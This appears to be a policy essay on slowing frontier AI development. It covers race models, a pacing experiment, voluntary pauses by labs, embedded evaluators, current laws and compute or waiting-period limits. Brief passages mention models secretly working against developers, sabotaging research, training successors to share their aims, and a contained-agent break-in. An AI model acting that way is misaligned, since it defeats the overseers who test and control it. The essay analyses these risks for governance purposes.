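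The 33% threshold is not reassuring for frontier AI, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn. They show that the result holds if the racers share the damage from a setback, but a loss of control over AI would also harm people who had no stake in the prize. If every setback did ten times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to 3%. Haste would then be worthwhile only in a very small range of risk, and a regulator would still have to form some view of the risk before deciding how much to restrict speed.

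### People in the same position

Simulated players copy whichever strategies earn more, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a version of the game for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. In each round, both players saw each other's previous choice and position, then chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps that also earned more immediately. After the fifth round, every round had a 20% chance of being the last.

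The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, whereas a single round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who were always safe would get 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So only the two riskier groups faced a dilemma.

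Participants chose the unsafe move 64% of the time on average in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). Contrary to their other main prediction, people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

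The 10% group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence that risk matters, because Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing earlier results, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

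The rival's last move predicted behaviour much better. Participants' odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it stops being significant if the analysis leaves out how people played in the first round. The estimate also changes direction for players who had just made an unsafe move. These findings came from exploring the data after the original predictions failed, so they need to be tested on new data.

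Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too. Still, companies could plausibly share the participants' habit of matching a rival's last move. That offers some hope for a company that slows down alone, because some rivals would then slow down too.

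### One careful laboratory among three

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan examines how far rivals would follow a company that slowed down. He puts three laboratories into the takeoff model from the previous section. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and they compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. A laboratory that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three arrive together. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everything for all three.

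Gan calculates how much cumulative hazard another month of delay must remove to be worth accepting. For the three laboratories acting together, the threshold is 0.0025, which is the cost of receiving their profits a month later at an interest rate of 3% a year. A laboratory acting alone counts only its third of the industry's hazard, which triples the threshold to 0.0075, and the fear of losing the prize adds another 0.075. A month's delay must therefore remove 33 times as much hazard for a laboratory to accept it alone as for all three to accept it together.

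In Gan's model, racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, takeoff takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan set the strength of competition to produce these figures, which match his full-speed scenario. If the laboratories instead follow a common rule that maximises their joint value, they put 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, takeoff takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 6%.

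The 69 months is not a forecast or a recommendation. In Gan's model, laboratories care only about what they own at the end, so they lose no sales by waiting, and the model leaves out the public's wish for better AI. If the common rule may delay the end by at most a year, its best result is an end at 30 months with a 47% probability of catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The gap is then much smaller, but the rule still removes most of the risk.

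If one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06% and the other two are free to respond, they reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. The rivals do less research because one competitor is no longer a threat, but they still compete with each other, and their research accounts for almost all the remaining danger. A milder cut by one laboratory, to 10%, does only slightly better in relative terms, achieving 30% of the improvement that would come if all three made the same cut.

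If the 75% were right, a fall of 18 percentage points would still be an enormous achievement for one company, but the company would sacrifice its business to achieve it. Under Gan's formulas, it would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

The number of competitors has a large effect in this model, as it does in Armstrong's. Gan finds that the research share rises from 11% with two laboratories to 95% with four, and the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect if speed is not restricted. When laboratories must each put 25% of their computing power into safety instead of 5%, they raise their research share to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 54%.

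Instead of following a common rule, every laboratory could immediately publish its capability findings, including its methods and not only benchmark scores. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each one's research would speed up all the others, so in the model they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan does not expect this to work as well in practice, because companies publish late and keep some research to themselves, and publishing would also give their findings to foreign competitors.

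### What companies have given up alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company had committed to pause development if it could not provide them, whether or not its rivals paused too. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change follows the logic of the two-company game, in which a company that commits to being careful whatever its rival does gets −2 if the rival goes fast.

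Yet companies did slow down alone later that year. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", which the company does not quantify. It complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and it presents the pause as a reason for shared standards. During one security drive it also halted a quarter of its production engineering projects, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

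Altman had sounded more willing to accept the disadvantage of slowing down alone in September, when he said that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness. In Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he adds that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before reassuring the public. A company can consistently start alone and then ask others to join, but by November he was putting more emphasis on the disadvantage of acting alone.

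Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

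The loss is smaller in Gan's model. A six-week delay that carried through in full to the finish would lower a laboratory's chance of the prize from 33% to about 31% against two equally placed rivals. Amodei may be right that the loss is larger, since Gan did not estimate the value of a lead from real markets, but Amodei is also describing a sacrifice by his own company.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. It accepts that the company probably postponed something, because its October share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements there carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. But it released new models on 22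 September and 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slower pace, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Releases bring in revenue, and the pauses mostly affected work that customers could not yet buy. Anthropic may have sacrificed more earlier, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

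These cases show that the two-company game underestimates companies' willingness to make small sacrifices. A company will stop for a few weeks to fix something it badly wants fixed. OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping its agents contained after the Hugging Face break-in, as Anthropic did in protecting its model weights from theft. None of the cases shows that a company would give up a year to reduce risks that fall mostly on other people.

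### Whether competition can reward caution

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not think the industry needs a coordinated slowdown, because companies already have reason to fix unsafe models. He pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to a September report by ETV Bharat. Companies do have this incentive, since a model that leaks customers' data or wrecks their files is a bad product, and a company that finds the fault before release will usually repair it.

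The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that harms people beyond the company and its customers. In the two-company game, the faster company already accounts for its own expected loss and still goes fast. Raising that loss above 333 would solve the problem, but a company cannot lose more than it has, however many people are harmed. Zuckerberg's incentive also works best on faults that appear in testing or annoy customers, and gives a company less reason to look for a danger that may appear only in a later model.

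Amodei believes that competition can spread responsible practices as well as punish bad products. His strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to adopt such practices first and let the market push others to follow. Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a particular practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

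In the game, this shrinks the reward for speed. If careful companies attracted so many good staff and customers that a faster rival won only 65 of the market, the rival would gain 15 in sales by speeding up and lose 18 to risk. Something like this may have happened with embedded evaluators, since Altman supported the idea soon after Anthropic committed to it. But a company can admit an evaluator without falling behind. If it copies a slowdown, it gives up its best chance to overtake the company that slowed down first, and few job applicants will know that it did so.

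Amodei also acknowledges that setting an example works better for the company in the lead, because it has more influence over the others, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the approach despite many mistakes, and he notes that the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. But a company that relies on this strategy has a reason of principle, as well as a commercial one, not to slow down very much by itself, since it would lose some of its influence along with its lead. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real", and UA.News quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

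## What a rule must cover and how compliance is checked

A law removes the penalty for caution only if no serious rival can avoid it. The fine in the two-company game worked because it applied to both companies and was larger than what either could gain by moving quickly. Real laws often don't meet these conditions, and a legislature could pass a long and costly law that doesn't change the race.

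### Four conditions

The rule has to cover every serious competitor. An exempt developer can continue at full speed, and companies that obey lose to it much as they would if they had slowed down voluntarily. Amodei uses this argument against self-regulation. According to Diario TI, he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and pharmaceuticals, because a single company that ignores its commitments could endanger the public. Stricter rules have to cover more companies, because the longer a rule delays the leaders, the more competitors could catch up. The leaders can ignore a company that is a year behind if the rule delays them by two months, but not if it delays them by two years.

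The rule also has to apply to training and internal use. If it covers only release, a company waiting for permission to sell a model can still use it to develop the next one.

The regulator has to notice a breach in time to act. Companies also need some assurance that their rivals are complying, because a company that suspects the others of cheating has a reason to cheat. Anyone can see a product launch, but a training run happens inside a data centre, where outsiders can't easily tell it from ordinary work for customers.

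Finally, the penalty has to exceed the gain from speed, after allowing for the chance that the company escapes punishment. Setting a fine is hard because nobody knows what a few months' lead is worth. An order not to use the model avoids this problem by taking away the gain. But the order has to come before the company has used the model to help build its successor, or the company keeps much of the benefit.

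### Amodei's outline for a law

The law that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 would bind only companies at the frontier. It has five principles, which Diario TI describes in some detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
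2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
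5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for example the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

Amodei also wants a federal AI law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that in most areas it would not preempt (override) state laws that go further. He thinks companies that comply with every AI regulation should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. But he doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and the two-company game supports this view.

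The outline handles training and internal use well, and a power to block is a stronger deterrent than most fines. It is weaker on how an official would decide to use that power. Amodei proposes no threshold values, which leaves the hardest decisions to the agency. The blogger thezvi, who supports most of the outline, points out that the major laboratories already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game.

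### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. An outsider who tests only the finished model may never learn that it misbehaved during training.

Anthropic announced the most extensive arrangement so far on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic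 may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the decision.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others receive less information. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews that they can't publish without permission.

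Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where US regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records. They report to the agency that employs them, which can order the bank to change its conduct, and they usually keep their findings confidential. METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, but no agency has to act on METR's findings.

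Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks this difference ruins the comparison. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He likens voluntary evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also worries that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what Anthropic pays its staff for the same work will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns a matching salary from the industry's funders is hardly independent.

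Karpf is right that a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily. The comparison with Arthur Andersen fits Accenture better than METR, whose publication rights make it harder for a company to suppress a bad finding. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

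The number of evaluators also limits what they can check. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier lab. They would have to read internal reviews, incident reports and training records while designing their own tests, and he expects them to miss things.

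OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of a model. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable.

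Apollo also can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He has a similar complaint about the laboratories in general, which he thinks have held back partly to protect their intellectual property. The criticism is sound, especially for checking a slowdown. An employee can follow up something odd in a part of the company that nobody planned to examine, whereas an evaluator with access to the material for one agreed question may never come across it. A company that wanted to break a pacing rule would do it in the places the evaluators had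 not asked to see.

### What present law can do

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of the laws already in force. It applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

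These powers mostly concern the market. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission could keep a dangerous model away from European customers but could not order an American company to stop training it. The loss of those customers might still persuade a company to train more carefully. Incident reporting has a gap too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident". The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for sale, so it might have fallen outside the Act.

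California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for any developer with these duties.

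A company that breaks its own published framework violates SB 53, so California could in principle fine a developer that promised to pause training under certain conditions and then carried on. But developers choose what to promise, so the law gives them a reason to promise little. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to thezvi.

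New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach. The legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. Anthropic's June policy proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, goes further than either state's law by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators. It also includes a power to block risky models and would let Congress override state law only with a federal system at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

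As introduced in 2025, another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. Amodei opposes this kind of protection because a certificate would excuse a company from liability for harm that the certifier had failed to foresee.

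President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of its board in charge of the results. The accord covers training, at least on paper. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. A company that breaks the accord currently faces embarrassment but no penalty, though the text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

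The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further than the accord. Its strictest duties would apply to companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Private assessors licensed by the Department of Commerce would judge whether such a company's safety framework is good enough, including for models it uses only internally. The government could impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe were imminent.

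| Measure | Who it binds | Main requirement | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers selling in the EU | Risk reduction, evaluation, incident reports | None directly; can remove a model from the EU market |
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | Disclosure | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Disclosure | None |
| SB 813 (California bill, as introduced) | Developers that volunteer | Certification | None |
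| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audit | None |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Larger developers, in tiers | Disclosure and audit | Possible emergency restrictions |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier companies | All five principles | Regulators could block it |

No measure in the table that is already in force lets an official stop a training run. A company that slows down in 2026 therefore has little legal protection against a rival that does not. The EU's fines would probably be too small to change this even if they applied to training. In the two-company game, a company with sales of 80 gains 12 by going fast, and a fine capped at 3% of sales would cost it at most 2.4.

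### Rules that favour the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that those rules serve the companies' own interests. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing capture by spreading fear and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Investors and founders make similar complaints. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warns in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) that without startups, large and wealthy companies will control the market.

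The objection that such rules favor incumbents applies even if everyone is honest. Anthropic already has risk reports, outside evaluators and a large safety staff, so a law requiring them would cost it little, while a newcomer would have to build everything from scratch. Approval also takes time. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, describes a hypothetical bridge inspection system in which only three firms are qualified and each appointment takes nine months. If a startup spending $20 million a month had to wait that long for an AI assessor, it would need another $180 million to cover its expenses in the meantime. An established company could cover its own from existing sales.

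A slowdown can also protect the leading companies even if it requires no paperwork. A newcomer catches up by improving faster than the leaders, so a limit on everyone's speed tends to preserve today's ranking. A regulator that can block models is also a target for capture. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and complains that Amodei says nothing about keeping the officials honest.

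Amodei responds by proposing to exempt smaller companies. This would solve most of the paperwork problem, since a startup far behind the frontier would face no new duties. It would do less for a newcomer about to reach the frontier, which would take on all the duties just as it became a real competitor. Company size is also a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train a frontier model and still avoid the strictest rules because its revenue fell below the limits in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. A test based on computing power or measured capability would work better.

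Even with the exemption, a slowdown can preserve the ranking of laboratories, but the design of the limit can prevent that. If a rule restricts only models that go beyond the current frontier, followers can catch up while the leaders wait. Amodei's capability thresholds could work this way. This conflicts somewhat with safety, because in Gan's model having more laboratories at the frontier makes the race faster and more dangerous. A government might reasonably accept a less open market for a time to avoid that, but it should admit that consumers and startups would be worse off.

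Having an agency set the standards answers a different part of the objection. Under the White House accord, the companies will write the standards together, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI's November proposal also relies on standards agreed among companies, with no specific role for government. An agency such as CAISI would at least make the final decision itself, though it might still depend on the companies for knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in a critique of an earlier OpenAI plan, argues that such requirements have unstated prerequisites. A regulator cannot enforce anything until there are methods of measurement and qualified assessors, and most of that expertise is now inside the companies.

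Two proposals would help address the shortage of assessors and their conflict of interest, though neither can create experienced assessors quickly. Anthropic's June proposal includes a system for rating and assigning assessors, so that companies can't pick the most lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would have a government watchdog check every year whether there are enough assessors and whether they are independent.

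Some critics fear the rules would be too easy on the leading companies. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. They say case-by-case approval could therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Exempting small companies would not address this problem. To address it, the regulator would have to be willing to refuse approval when the evidence is unclear, which is the power Le Pogam fears.

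A company's position on state law and liability can help reveal its motives. A company seeking protection would want a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields anyone who complies from liability. Amodei rejects both the override and the shield in his outline. But Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei says that passing as much of his outline as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will continue to oppose strong legislation, and suggests that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and ask the company to support it.

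## Waiting periods and limits on research compute

Most of Amodei's outline relies on somebody judging how dangerous a model is. His speed limit on recursive self-improvement needs less judgment, because it would apply to every model that is much more capable, even one that had passed all its tests. Other proposals slow development by capping the computing power, or compute, that a company can use for one training run or for research as a whole. Such rules are useful when nobody can measure safety well, but they also hold back models that would have done no harm.

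### How a waiting period works

Amodei's speed limit targets full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks models may soon be capable of. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, the wait of 60 to 90 days exempts safety work and is a starting point that a qualified agency could extend. A company could keep using its older models in the meantime, so what it loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research.

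Suppose a company needs 12 units of research to build its next model but must wait three months before using its new model for that research. The old model supports 1 unit a month, so the company completes 3 units during the wait and has 9 left. If the new model supports 2 units a month, those 9 take 4.5 months, and the whole job takes 7.5 months instead of the 6 it would take without the wait. If the new model supports 10 units a month, they take 0.9 months, and the job takes 3.9 months instead of 1.2. The wait increases the total time by a quarter in the first case and more than triples it in the second.

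As long as the old model can't finish the job during the wait,

added delay = length of wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

A new model causes no delay if it is no better at research than the old one. The limit matters more as AI takes over more of the research, which is when Amodei wants it to matter.

Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days would add 7 days in the first case and about 13 in the second. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Amodei says even this is enough to stop a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He calls it an experiment, not a permanent commitment. Two weeks will not slow the company much, but Anthropic will have to decide which uses of a model count as capability research, and a law would raise the same question.

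A fixed wait becomes weaker if research keeps accelerating. In the next example, every model doubles the speed of research, each successor still needs 12 units, and a company has just finished model 1, which supports 2 units a month:

| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Month 6 | Month 7.5 |
| 3 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
| 4 | Month 10.5 | Month 15 |
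| 5 | Month 11.25 | Month 16.5 |

The three-month wait delays model 5 by more than five months. But model 5 still arrives only six weeks after model 4, because by then an older model whose wait has already ended can do all the work of developing it in six weeks. So a three-month wait does not guarantee three months between generations, and the agency's power to extend the wait could be the most important part of the rule.

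### Getting around the wait

A regulator would have to know when a model finished training, whether it was much more capable than earlier ones, and what the company's staff were using it for. A company could exploit gaps in the regulator's knowledge of any of these.

The end of training is hard to date, as one reader pointed out in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. A company could declare a model finished, continue reinforcement learning during the 60-day waiting period, and then start using the improved version immediately. The regulator could restart the clock whenever further training noticeably improved the model's capability, but it would then need to test the model repeatedly.

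Because the wait applies only to a model that is "much more capable", a company could also avoid it by producing a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. Comparing each model with the most recent one that had completed a full waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor, would mostly prevent this.

The safety exemption is the most difficult part. Teaching a model not to cheat on programming tasks makes it both safer and better at programming, so a company could honestly describe the work as safety work or as capabilities work. Tech Trenches objects that under the 14-day rule Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt, and that nobody outside the company can observe those decisions. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to observe them, but they cannot make the company change them.

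The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer version, under which companies could not use a model for AI research and development until nine months after it finished training. In the 12-unit example, that would lengthen the work to 10.5 months with the moderately better model and to 9.3 months with the much better one. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Companies would probably sell a model before they could use it for research, so the public would see its capabilities earlier than it does now. People who doubt that AI will speed up research dramatically have less reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

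The project would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Auditors would judge whether a model's activity counted as AI research, which the project thinks is feasible "with some iteration". The reader who raised the dating problem also worried that capabilities would build up for nine months without real-world feedback on alignment. Customers would supply some feedback, but not on how the model behaves when it does AI research, which is the use the rule is meant to make safer.

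### Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of computing operations. A run's total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the run's length in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations.

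California's SB 53 uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers have duties, whereas a cap would prohibit training runs above such a threshold. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) discusses a treaty proposal with a ceiling a hundred times lower. A cap appeals to regulators because the amount of compute a run will use is known before it begins. A large run also occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months, which makes it hard to hide from an inspector with access to the data centre.

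As algorithms improve, the amount of compute used to train a model becomes a less reliable guide to what it can do. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then after three years a developer working under a fixed cap can train a model that would originally have needed eight times as much compute as the cap allows. The regulator can lower the cap to compensate, but companies keep most of their algorithmic progress secret, so it would have to guess by how much.

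A developer can also train several smaller, specialized models, each below the limit, and combine them in one product. Applying the limit to the total compute used to train all the models in a system would deal with this, as would limiting a company's total training compute.

The third way round a cap is inference, which means running a finished model. Models do better on hard problems when given longer to work on them, and a cap on training does not count the compute this uses. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences depend on whether companies use the extra inference to serve customers or as part of a more complex training process inside the laboratory. In the second case, a model could spend months generating and checking solutions to train its successor. The successor's final training run might be small even though the whole effort was enormous, so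 a cap would have to include the compute used to produce the training data.

### Dividing a company's compute

A government could limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research, instead of limiting each training run. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals begin with the simplest version, which requires a company to use all its compute to serve outside customers. The company could not train any models, so the rule amounts to a pause, and the project offers it only as a stopgap. Engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and the company might stockpile data for later training.

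The longer-lasting version requires at least 70% of compute to go to customers and, for example, 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. The project assumes the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research would. It is sure that aggressive limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members disagree about imposing aggressive limits now, but all favour trying a moderate version.

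In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (November 2026) explain how a regulator could measure the division of compute between capability research and other uses. Each company would record all its compute in a database, in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for an hour). Each entry would include details such as the kind of work, the user, the chip, the model and the data. The company would adjust for differences between chips, then publish the totals for capability research and for everything else. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers get 51%. Dean and Larsen say the same records could also help verify a waiting period.

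Dean and Larsen do not think these records would be enough on their own, since a real slowdown would give companies a strong reason to falsify them. They believe that with additional checks, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 20% limit could be using 26% for research, which would be tolerable. The same error would be much more serious under a 5% limit, because the company could be using 11%, more than twice what the rule allowed.

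A company could also evade the customer requirement without falsifying anything. A friendly outside firm could buy access to the company's model, use it to generate training data, and sell the data back. The company could also train on records of how its ordinary customers used the model. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce these bans if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer to have auditors inside the company as well.

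To stop companies from relabelling capability research as safety work, the project would make them publish the results and nearly all the code from research done under their safety allocation. A company that used the allocation to improve capabilities would then pay the whole cost of the research and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would only have to check whether the company had published the work, not decide whether it counted as safety research.

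Requiring publication is a clever answer, but it could make the research less useful, because researchers may avoid testing their ideas on a company's best models if doing so would expose its methods. The project would therefore begin with a requirement of about 5%, allow some code to stay secret, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. It also considers keeping the safety research private and having auditors estimate how much it helps capabilities, but this would bring back the judgment that publication was supposed to avoid.

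Even with perfect compliance, a limit on research compute slows progress by a smaller percentage than it cuts compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, cutting the research share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by about 70% but speed by only about 45%. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses similar reasoning to reach the reassuring conclusion that American laboratories could give up much of their compute and lose less ground than people expect. But if progress slows only a little, the limit also gains little time.

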